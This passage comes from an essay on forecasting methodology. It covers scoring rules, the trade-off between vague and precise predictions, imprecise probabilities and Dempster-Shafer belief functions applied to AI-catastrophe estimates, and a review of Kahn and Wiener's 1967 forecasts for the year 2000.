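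People can also misuse this multiplication, because a low probability for one story doesn't necessarily mean a low probability for the outcome. If ten independent routes led to the same invention, each with a probability of 0.11, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 68 percent. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a single route has to show that those steps are necessary. Whether they are is the main question about the paper that puts transformative AI by 2043 below 1 percent.

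Each step's probability also has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. A team that has solved nine hard problems has shown that it is good at solving them, so its chance of solving the tenth may be higher than 80 percent. The number of steps the analyst divides the story into also matters. A single step with a probability of 0.8 is equivalent to two steps with probabilities of about 0.89 each. Someone who habitually assigns 0.8 to anything that seems likely will get 0.64 for the pair, and can make almost any outcome look improbable by splitting it into enough steps.

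### The mathematics forecast again

The imaginary forecaster of 2020 had three ways to word her prediction about AI and mathematics, and each more detailed wording entails the less detailed ones. The following probabilities are assumed, for the sake of illustration:

- AI will help mathematicians: 0.99.
- AI will prove a famous open conjecture by 2030: 0.1.
- AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026: about 0.00017, or 1 in 6,000.

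The last figure assumes that if AI proves any famous conjecture in the 2020s, there is a 0.2 chance that it proves the Riemann hypothesis in that decade, and that each of the 120 months is equally likely:

0.1 × 0.2 × 1/120 ≈ 0.00017

Leaving out the name of the theorem and the month therefore makes the prediction 600 times as likely. Broadening it further to "AI will help mathematicians" makes it only about ten times as likely again, and removes nearly everything a reader might want to know. A mathematics department planning its doctoral training could have used a forecast that machines had a one-in-ten chance of soon proving famous conjectures, but would have learned nothing from a forecast that AI would help.

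The forecaster could have published all three wordings, each with its own credence, and let readers use whichever suited them. A forecaster has to choose between detail and safety only if she wants to make a single unqualified prediction and be right.

### The trade-off does not settle how vague to be

The best forecast would be "something will happen or it won't" if only security mattered, and the most detailed story anyone could invent if only definiteness did. Rescher's law gives no reason to stop at any particular point between these extremes.

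Dorst and Mandelkern give an example in which guesses with different amounts of detail are all reasonable. Latif has been accepted by four law schools. Judging by past applicants, there is a 38 percent chance that he will choose Yale, 30 percent Harvard, 20 percent Stanford and 12 percent New York University. "Yale" is a reasonable guess, although it is probably wrong. "Yale or Harvard" and "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" are also reasonable.

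The best of these guesses depends on how many points a correct one earns. Suppose a correct guess earns one point for every school it excludes, and a wrong guess earns nothing. "Yale" then earns 3 × 0.38 = 1.14 points on average and "Yale or Harvard" earns 2 × 0.68 = 1.36, so the vaguer guess is better. If the reward is instead the square of the number of schools excluded, "Yale" earns 9 × 0.38 = 3.42 on average and "Yale or Harvard" earns 4 × 0.68 = 2.72, so the more specific guess is better even though the probabilities are the same.

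Some vague answers are worse than others that are equally vague. The guess "Yale or NYU" excludes as many schools as "Yale or Harvard" but is less likely to be right. A forecaster who wants a safer prediction should add the most likely possibility she has left out. If she names two possible power sources for a submarine and omits one she thinks is more likely than either, her prediction is less safe than an equally vague one that includes it.

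How much detail is worth having depends mainly on the decision. Rescher remarks that we needn't know exactly how much it will rain to decide to take an umbrella. A hospital choosing between a five-year and a ten-year lease on a scanner needs to know whether a much better scanner is likely to appear in years six to ten. It doesn't need to know how the new scanner would work, but a forecast that one will appear "this century" would be too vague to help.

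Scientists often accept less security in return for more detail. Rescher's example is the statement that lead melts at 327.7 degrees Celsius, which is meant to be true of every pure piece, so one careful measurement could refute it. "Peaches are delicious" has so many unspoken exceptions that a single bad peach doesn't refute it. He points out that physicists can also make safer, looser claims, such as that matter is made of atoms with roughly the properties we now ascribe to them. But he doesn't recommend security for its own sake, because truth is "too cheap and easy" when it is uninformative. Although Popper doubted prophecy, he too preferred theories that rule out a great deal, since they are easier to test.

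### What listeners reward

Rescher gives "more than ten and less than ten billion" as a correct but not particularly helpful answer to the question of how many people live in Shanghai. Similarly, the psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster observe in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990) that a forecast of inflation between 1 and 55 percent is very likely to be true but seems vacuous.

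*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes an experiment that measured how much accuracy people will give up for information. Participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. They knew that the correct answer was 159, which only the wide estimate contained, yet 90 percent of them preferred the narrow one.

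This preference can make sense. Someone booking a hall for the delegates would do better with the narrow estimate, whose upper end is off by only nine. But the preference gives forecasters a reason to claim more precision than they have. Yaniv and Foster note that listeners reward an informative answer immediately but can't reward accuracy until the truth is known. In long-range forecasting, that may be decades later, after the forecaster has retired.

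Yaniv and Foster's other experiments show that people's estimates can be much too narrow. They asked 43 people to answer 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 95 percent sure contained the answer. Only 43 percent of the ranges did. To reach 95 percent, the typical participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States would then become a range from below zero to 740 million. Specialists may not do much better. Yaniv and Foster cite a study of business managers whose 90 percent ranges, for quantities in their own industries, contained the truth between 38 and 58 percent of the time.

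The ranges were still useful, because a participant's errors tended to be larger on the questions where they gave wider ranges. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading an intuitive range as a sign of the likely size of the error, not as a set of limits. A reader could therefore treat an expert's "2035 to 2045" as a guess of 2040 that might easily be off by ten years.

When people know very little, any answer they feel sure of is too broad to be worth giving. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people in this position often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, even though they could choose how precise to be. When "don't know" was available, they could use it instead. Expert surveys about distant technologies could offer the same option, since respondents who have to name a year will do so even if they have no grounds for it.

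Vague forecasts are also harder to learn from. In an example of Rescher's, you believe that Smith bought some furniture because you think he bought a table, but he actually bought a chair. Your belief is true, but it is too general to expose your mistake. A forecaster who predicted long-range submarines because she expected hydrogen peroxide to power them would also have been right for the wrong reason. If she had written down her reason, she and her readers could have found out that that reason was wrong.

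### What rounding a probability loses

Besides describing an event vaguely, forecasters can be vague about its probability, but this is less useful than it seems.

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the officer who drafted the advice expected readers to take this as "not too good", while Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. The vague phrase made the advice no safer, because it hid the advisers' estimate of the odds without making the predicted event any less specific.

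Many analysts defend such phrases by saying that world politics is too complex for exact probabilities. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers forecast the answers to 380 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category and calculated how much worse the Brier score became. With two categories, every forecast above 50 percent became 75 percent. This is like using phrases such as "we judge that", which show only that the analyst thinks a claim is more likely than not.

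| Categories | Average loss, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as US intelligence defined them in 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three ("low", "moderate" or "high" confidence) | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers each year. Their percentage losses from rounding are so large partly because their Brier scores were already very low. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.98 to an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 0.75 raises the score to 0.0625. The superforecasters' median losses were much smaller, at about 10 percent with seven equal categories and 142 percent with two.

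Rounding ordinary forecasters' predictions to seven categories made their scores only 1.9 percent worse on average. That average loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss was. When their forecasts were close to 0 or 100 percent, rounding slightly improved the typical score, presumably because some forecasters had been too sure of themselves. The case against rounding to two or three categories is much stronger, since rounding to two made scores an average of 15 percent worse even for untrained people working alone.

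Everyone in the study gave numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards, so it didn't directly compare words with numbers. More importantly for technology forecasting, people made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer forecasts, but they say they can't tell from their data what happens over several years. In a thirty-year forecast, which covers more than a hundred times as long a period, the difference between 12 and 14 percent probably means nothing. But "unlikely" covers both 1 and 10 percent, and that difference could still decide whether a government prepares for something.

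People understandably round their estimates to avoid suggesting too much accuracy. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2023) imagines giving a 12 percent chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan within the year. Listeners may think he is claiming to be accurate to the nearest percent, an impression he could avoid by saying "10 percent" or "pretty unlikely". He instead recommends giving the number and describing its resilience, meaning how well it would hold up if the forecaster learned more. For example, a forecaster could say "12 percent, but a day's research might easily move me to 5 or 25". This conveys the uncertainty without discarding the estimate.

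### Paying for width and for misses

Calibration alone doesn't discourage useless answers. When Yaniv and Foster showed students the 95 percent task, some pointed out that they could answer "zero to one billion" to 95 percent of the questions and give absurdly narrow ranges for the rest. Their answers would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

The interval score prevents this by adding the width of a range to a penalty for missing. If a forecaster says that an event has an 80 percent chance of falling between years l and u, with equal chances of falling on either side, and it happens in year x, her score is

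(u − l) + 10 × (number of years by which x falls outside the range)

The multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability she leaves outside the range, so an 80 percent range gives 2/0.2 = 10. Lower scores are better here. Some statisticians reverse the sign, but most of the recent literature does not, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

Suppose that one forecaster gives 2030–2040 as her 80 percent range for some invention and another gives 2026–2100.

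| Year of the event | Score for 2030–2040 | Score for 2026–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10 | 74 |
| 2045 | 10 + 10 × 5 = 60 | 74 |
| 2050 | 10 + 10 × 10 = 110 | 74 |

If the event happens in 2045, the narrow range scores better even though it misses the date and the wide range includes it. The wide range scores better only if the event happens after the middle of 2046. This matches the preference Yaniv and Foster found for a near miss over a range too wide to be useful.

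The score also gives each forecaster a reason to be honest. Moving the end of the range one year later adds a certain one-point penalty but avoids a ten-point penalty if the event comes later still. This is worthwhile if she thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the event will come after the end of her range. The same reasoning applies to the beginning, so her best range leaves a 10 percent chance on each side. The second forecaster should therefore end her range at 2100 only if she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the invention will come after that. If she chose 2100 to be safe and believes the chance is 3 percent, she is making her expected score worse.

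A forecaster who knows her own credences and has a target level, such as 80 percent, can work out how wide to make her range. Somebody still has to choose the level, which should depend on how bad it would be for the event to fall outside the range. The forecaster also has to deal with inventions that may never come, because if one never does, the penalty for missing the range grows without limit. The simplest solution is to give one probability that the event will happen by 2100 and a separate range for the date if it does.

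### Justified vagueness and evasion

"Fusion will become important" sounds cautious because it is vague about the event. In 2045 the forecaster could point to a power station, a successful experiment or a large research budget, and claim to have been right. "There is a 10 percent chance that a fusion power station will supply a national grid throughout some calendar year before 2045" also sounds cautious, but it specifies the event and is uncertain only about whether it will happen. One outcome can't show that 10 percent was wrong, but anyone can add the forecast to a record of others and calculate a Brier score. People who think the future is very uncertain can express this fully with a probability, so their uncertainty doesn't justify leaving the event vague.

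A forecaster is justified in leaving out a detail that depends on something she can't know. If the method may require a concept that nobody has yet, she should predict the capability and leave the method open. She is justified in giving a wide range of dates when a narrower one would leave out years that she considers reasonably likely. In both cases she can explain what she doesn't know, and if somebody asks for more detail, she can offer a narrower prediction with a lower credence.

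Evasion usually shows when a forecaster later defends a weaker claim than the one she made when giving advice. Suppose a consultant tells a bank that quantum computers will transform its business within ten years, and persuades it to spend 20 million dollars preparing. Ten years later, the bank has found no use for a quantum computer, but the consultant says the prediction was right because quantum computers forced the bank to change its encryption. She is now defending a vague prediction, although the bank paid for a definite one. The bank could have protected itself by asking at the start what it would see after ten years if the prediction were wrong. If the consultant couldn't answer, the bank would have had no reason to spend the money.

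Terms with unclear boundaries are the hardest to excuse, because they make a forecast difficult to judge without necessarily making it more probable. The army scientists who graded the military forecasts of the 1990s had to guess what some of the forecasts meant. A forecaster may have no better word for something that doesn't exist yet, but she can describe a few things that would count and a few that wouldn't. For example, someone predicting a "household robot" by 2040 could add that a machine that clears the table and washes the dishes would count, but a vacuum cleaner would not.

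## Whether ignorance should be expressed as a range of probabilities

Someone who predicts a household robot by 2040, and says what would count as one, still has to decide how likely it is. She may feel that saying "35 percent" would overstate what she knows, and prefer "10 to 60 percent". Philosophers call such a range an imprecise probability. A range of dates is different, because "an 80 percent chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2040" still gives a single probability.

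Many philosophers and statisticians think that people with weak evidence should express their uncertainty as a range of probabilities. Others think that a fully rational person always assigns a single probability, however little she knows. People who follow these two views can make different decisions on the same evidence.

### Why weak evidence might call for a range

Halpern (2018) argues in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* that probability represents ignorance badly, and contrasts a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias. A credence of 0.5 in heads seems right for the fair coin. It is also the obvious credence for the coin of unknown bias, but only because there is no evidence favouring either side.

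The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this as a difference in the weight of evidence (how much there is) rather than its balance (which way it points). The economist John Maynard Keynes noted in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. A range can show the difference, with exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and anything from 0 to 1 for the other.

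Elga (2010) opposes ranges, but *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* contains one of the best examples in their favour. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics about such bags, and 54 percent seems no better than 18 or 91. Elga quotes Keynes as saying there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability" about matters such as the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention. Long-range forecasters often deal with questions of this kind.

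Sometimes a range follows from arithmetic. Suppose an electric airliner needs a better battery, which has a 0.7 probability of being developed, and a lighter motor, which has a 0.6 probability. If we don't know how the two developments are related, the probability of getting both could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities to get 0.42 assumes that the developments are independent.

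People who favour single numbers can say that weak evidence makes a number less resilient, meaning that new information changes it easily. Seeing a coin land heads hardly changes the estimate of someone who has already seen a hundred tosses, but it matters a lot to someone who has seen none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this gives no reason to prefer betting on a coin known to be fair over one whose bias is unknown, since the two bets have the same expected value. The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should have that preference. Elga's view also allows two rational people with the same evidence to have different credences, as long as each of them has one number.

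### A committee of probabilities

The usual way to define a range of probabilities formally is to replace the single probability function with a set of them. The set is like a committee in which each member has a precise opinion that fits the evidence.

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle shows how this works. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The committee has a member for every possible proportion. Each gives red a probability of 1/3, blue some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the rest. Here are four bets that each pay $1:

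| The bet wins if the marble is | Expected value across the committee |
|---|---|
| red | $0.33 |
| blue | $0 to $0.67 |
| red or yellow | $0.33 to $1 |
| blue or yellow | $0.67 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single value of b is consistent with both preferences, because preferring red to blue requires b to be below 1/3, while preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires it to be above 1/3. But someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected value will have both preferences.

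This explains the choices but doesn't show that they are rational. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have suggested that people may simply suspect that whoever offers the bets has rigged the urn. Some experiments have also found the pattern less common than researchers have assumed.

When new evidence arrives, each member of the committee updates separately. Suppose the members' credences that a new type of battery will work range from 0.1 to 0.8. Engineers then build a successful prototype, which is four times as likely if the battery will work as if it won't. Multiplying each member's odds by four moves the range to about 0.31 to 0.94. A range of 0 to 1 would stay the same after any number of such prototypes, because the members at 0 and 1 never move and the others still fill every point in between. That range is therefore a poor starting point for learning from evidence,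 although it seems the natural way to express complete ignorance.

### Belief and Plausibility

Another approach, from the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, keeps the evidence for a claim separate from the evidence against it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a May brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends this method to policymakers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.)

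Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. He gives three answers to the question of how far to expect a star:

- Belief is the strength of the evidence in favour. You know of one star among six sides, so it is 1/6.
- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against. Two sides are certainly blank, so it is 4/6.
- The best estimate of the probability is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

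He writes an expert's opinion about a catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1, and for a star on the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is

C / (C + N)

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] therefore both give a probability of 0.25. An expert with the first triplet thinks she has all the relevant evidence, and that it leaves a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. Further research would not help, so a policymaker might as well decide now. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way. Her Plausibility is 0.997, and one good study could change her mind completely, so the policymaker has a strong reason to pay for it. Lohn adds that some disagreements may come from people answering different questions, and that even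 estimates of extinction risk that differ 250-fold are mathematically compatible with the same Belief.

The formula for the probability assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence we have. If we instead assume that each unseen side is equally likely to be a star or a blank, the probability of a star is 5/12. Under this second assumption, the probability for [0.25, 0.75, 0] stays at 0.25, but the probability for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] rises from 0.25 to 0.499. When this much evidence is missing, the probability depends almost entirely on what the analyst assumes about it, which supports Lohn's complaint about asking only for a probability.

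Any claim that nobody has investigated has a Plausibility of 1, and so does its opposite. Lohn expects that large Plausibility numbers may motivate stronger action on AI, but a government can't use them to decide which of many unstudied dangers to spend money addressing.

### Combining experts

Lohn then considers two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident that a catastrophe will happen. An analyst first has to decide what to do with the remaining 85 and 80 percent.

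If the remainder is all certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement that there will be a catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement that there won't. The rest is conflict:

(0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, so Belief becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.042. Lohn also works through two other cases. In one, the remainder is all ignorance. In the other, the analyst considers each expert only 30 percent reliable and so moves 70 percent of each triplet to ignorance.

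| What the analyst assumes | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder is ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Experts are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Experts are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Experts are 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

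Belief varies more than tenfold even though the experts gave the same answers, "15 percent" and "20 percent", every time. Most of the variation comes from how the analyst interprets those answers.

Logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average, is meant for experts who have studied the same evidence. The other two rules treat each expert as a separate source of evidence. Dempster's 0.042 is lower than either expert's figure. This is reasonable if both started from even odds and then found separate evidence against a catastrophe. But if both had started at 10 percent, each must have found evidence for a catastrophe, and Bayes' theorem would put the combined probability at about 28 percent. If they had read the same articles, logarithmic pooling would apply and give about 17 percent.

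Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results when experts strongly disagree. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99 percent sure that it is concussion. Each gives the remaining 1 percent to a brain tumour. Because the tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, the rule discards everything else and gives the tumour a Belief of 1. Yager's rule gives it a Belief of 0.0001 and counts the rest as ignorance.

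Lohn calls these varied and sometimes strange results an important shortcoming, and says that no single rule is always right. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. They may be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice giving, but they may do better if an expert's reliability is easier to judge than her claim. His main aim is clearer communication. He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. This is good advice even for someone who rejects all the rules for combining the answers.

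### Turning down a sure gain

Elga's argument for single numbers is about what people with ranges would do. Let H be any uncertain claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers you two bets, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

You know that both offers are coming, you will learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about money. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga thinks no rational person would refuse both.

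With a single credence p in H, the bets have expected values of

A: 15 − 25p

B: 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking if the probability p is below 0.6, and bet B is worth taking if p is above 0.4, so at least one is worth taking whatever the value of p. If p is instead a range from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Because both ranges include losses and gains, it seems natural to say that each bet is optional, which would allow you to refuse both.

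Elga looks for a rule that would forbid this and rejects each candidate. If you bet according to the midpoint, 0.45, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45 to you, which is no less arbitrary than a precise credence. You could narrow your range to fit each choice, but then putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain. You could also require your choices to fit together as a plan or a sequence. Elga objects that refusing B has the same consequences whether or not you refused A earlier, so the earlier refusal should make no difference if you care only about consequences.

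In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) acknowledges a gap in his argument, which is that someone who always chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value will take both bets. She foresees that if she accepts A, she will also accept B, because adding B turns a possible loss into a sure gain, and that if she refuses A, she will refuse B too. But Elga notes that this rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

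The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies more generally that any two options someone can't compare can cause trouble over a series of choices. A student who can't rank medicine against music may drop one and then the other and end up with neither, but this doesn't show that she must have had an exact exchange rate between them. The reply seems sound, because Elga's case shows that acting on a range can be dangerous, not that the evidence supported a single number. But a government unsure whether fusion will work could still refuse, one at a time, a programme that pays off if it does and another that pays off if it doesn't, although funding both would have left it better off either way. It can avoid this by considering the two programmes together.

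### Learning that widens the range

The philosopher Roger White raised a different problem in 2010. Suppose a friend knows whether a drug passed its trial, and you have no idea. She paints over both sides of a fair coin so you can't tell heads from tails, then writes the true answer, "passed" or "failed", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "passed" face up.

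Before you looked, your credence in heads was 0.5. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the drug passed, so your credence in heads has to equal your credence that the drug passed. If that ranged from 0 to 1, your credence in heads now does too. It would have widened in the same way if "failed" had landed face up. Philosophers call this kind of widening "dilation".

White thinks something is wrong with ranges, because it is odd to have a credence of 0.5 in heads now if you already know that it will be "0 to 1" in a minute, whatever you see. Someone with a single credence doesn't have this problem. If she thinks the drug had a 90 percent chance of passing, seeing "passed" would move her credence in heads to 0.9 and seeing "failed" would move it to 0.1, and these average out to 0.5.

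Defenders of ranges reply that every member of the committee reasons this way. The ranges after "passed" and "failed" look the same, but the sets behind them differ, because members who are confident that the drug passed expect heads in one case and tails in the other. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but learning something may still make it harder to decide what to do. Dilation also shows that the width of a range is an unreliable measure of how little evidence there is. Two good witnesses who contradict each other can also leave a wide range, even though they have provided plenty of evidence.

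### Scoring a range

The Brier score encourages honest reporting, because a forecaster with a credence of 0.4 gets her best expected score by reporting 0.4. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting her actual credence always gives a forecaster a better expected score than any other report. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities if the score has to be a single number.

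An example shows the difficulty. Suppose we score the range "0.2 to 0.6" by averaging the Brier scores of its two ends. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who gives the range does worse whatever happens, so she has a reason to say 0.4 instead. We could improve the scores for the range to 0.35 and 0.15, but then someone whose credence really is 0.4 would do better by pretending to have a range. Making the scores equal would leave nobody with a reason to prefer the honest answer. (The interval score for dates avoids this problem because the forecaster's range comes from a single set of probabilities.)

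The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of ranges, also holds that credences are rational because of their accuracy, or closeness to the truth. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that he can't hold both views.

It may still be possible to find out someone's range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, ask which single forecasts a person would find acceptable under an ordinary proper score. If she accepts any forecast that is best under at least one probability in her range, her acceptable forecasts are exactly the probabilities in that range. If she instead judges each forecast by its worst expected score across the range, the method reveals only one number. Under the Brier score, this is 50 percent if her range includes it, and otherwise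 the end of the range closest to 50 percent. Someone whose range is 0.1 to 20 percent would report 20 percent, which doesn't reveal the lower end.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes a way to score ranges that involves the person who will use the forecast. The user tells the forecaster which rules she might use to turn a range into a decision, such as averaging it or preparing for the worst, and how likely she is to use each. The score depends on a random choice among these rules, because a forecaster who knew the rule in advance could tailor the answer to it. An honest range then has the best expected score. This could work for a company that commissions a forecast, but less well for a published forecast whose readers will use it in many ways. For now, forecasters who want a track record that others can compare with their own should probably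 give a single number, even if they add a range.

### One precaution under several rules

Suppose a government thinks that a new technology has between a 0.1 and a 20 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost $1,000 million. It can prevent the accident by spending $50 million now. If it wants to minimise its expected loss, it should spend the money when the probability is above 5 percent, and that threshold is inside the range.

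| Rule | Expected loss without the precaution | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single number: the midpoint, about 10% | $100 million | Yes |
| Single number: the geometric mean, about 1.4% | $14 million | No |
| Worst case: 20% | $200 million | Yes |
| Mixed: one-fifth weight on the worst case, the rest on the best | $41 million | No |
| Mixed: half the weight on each | $100 million | Yes |

Requiring a single probability doesn't determine the decision, because the official still has to choose the number. The midpoint and the geometric mean are both reasonable summaries of a range whose ends differ 200-fold, but they lead to opposite decisions. A more permissive rule, which allows any option that is best for some probability in the range, would let the government choose either option.

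Under the mixed rule, the government buys the precaution if it gives the worst case a weight of more than about a quarter. An official who prefers a single probability to a range does the same arithmetic if she thinks the probability of the accident is either 0.1 or 20 percent and gives the higher figure a one-in-four chance of being correct. But her quarter is a belief about the accident, which evidence could change, while the government chooses its weight according to how cautious it wants to be.

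Following the worst-case rule is different from believing that the probability is 20 percent. Suppose a research project, also costing $50 million, has between a 0.1 and a 20 percent chance of earning $1,000 million. In the worst case, the chance is 0.1 percent and the project is worth only $1 million. The government would therefore pay to prevent the accident but not to pursue an equally large and equally uncertain benefit, whereas an official who used 10 percent for both would pay for both.

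The rules also lead to different decisions about research. Suppose a $2 million study would reveal whether the true probability is 0.1 percent or 20 percent, and the official considers these equally likely. Without the study, she spends $50 million on the precaution. With it, she is equally likely to spend the $50 million or accept an expected loss of $1 million, so her expected cost, including the study, is $27.5 million. She can therefore see the value of learning more even though she uses a single probability. Someone who follows the worst-case rule refuses the study, because in the worst case she buys the precaution anyway and pays $52 million in total. This seems a serious fault in the rule when there is time to investigate, though it matters less when there isn't.

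Choosing a rule means deciding whether the government should worry more about wasting $50 million or about suffering an accident it could have prevented, which the evidence can't determine. Singh and colleagues leave this choice to the decision-maker, which seems right for public risks, since officials have to answer for the result. A forecaster who reports only the 20 percent figure to be safe, or only the 1.4 percent figure to avoid alarm, makes the choice for those officials without telling them.

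Giving the whole range leaves the choice open, but only to the extent that its limits are well founded. Critics of ranges ask why someone who can't justify a precise probability should be able to justify two precise limits. The usual answer is that a range is a simplified model, like a map, and should be only as detailed as its use requires. In this case, if the upper limit came from the most worried of ten experts, leaving her out might lower it to 4 percent, and even the worst-case rule would then reject the precaution. The forecaster should therefore say where each limit came from and whether it allows for outcomes that nobody has listed.

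## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

A forecaster choosing a range can check how far off similar earlier forecasts were. Many twentieth-century forecasts were for dates that have now passed, so they are also a test of the arguments that nobody can foresee technology in detail. If those arguments are right, forecasters should have had some success predicting what machines would be able to do, but much less predicting new scientific ideas or how people would use the machines.

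### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half of 100 innovations forecast in *The Year 2000* had appeared on time. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities independently marked each forecast. The scale ran from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true) through 2 ("Okay") and 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower,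 and about 45 of the 100 did.

The judges gave some of their best marks to forecasts of satellite broadcasts received directly at home and widespread use of computers in business, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in the other fields.

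The scale mixes accuracy with difficulty, because a "Bingo" has to be remarkable as well as true. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If four judges thought a forecast was remarkably accurate and four thought the innovation had not arrived at all, the forecast's average would be 2 and it would count as accurate. Muehlhauser notes that the judges disagreed most about loosely worded items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

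Kahn and Wiener also seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that a responsible expert could argue for the great likelihood of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 percent of cases. Muehlhauser thinks they expected that many to come true, because they put 25 "less likely" innovations on a separate list at even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83 percent, so they should have considered everything on the main list likelier than that. Assigning a probability of 0.9 to each of the 100 innovations would have given a Brier score of about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from assigning 0.5 to each. Muehlhauser allows for some doubt, since Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

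The economist John Kay reviewed the Hudson Institute's forecasts shortly before they fell due, in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He wrote that anyone who had extended the past pace of change from 1966 would have expected far more progress than occurred in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 can fail if progress is slower than expected, but not if it is faster. Forecasters who underestimated electronics would therefore have scored well on it, so the 80 percent may reflect their underestimates rather than accurate foresight.

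### Weapons for 2020

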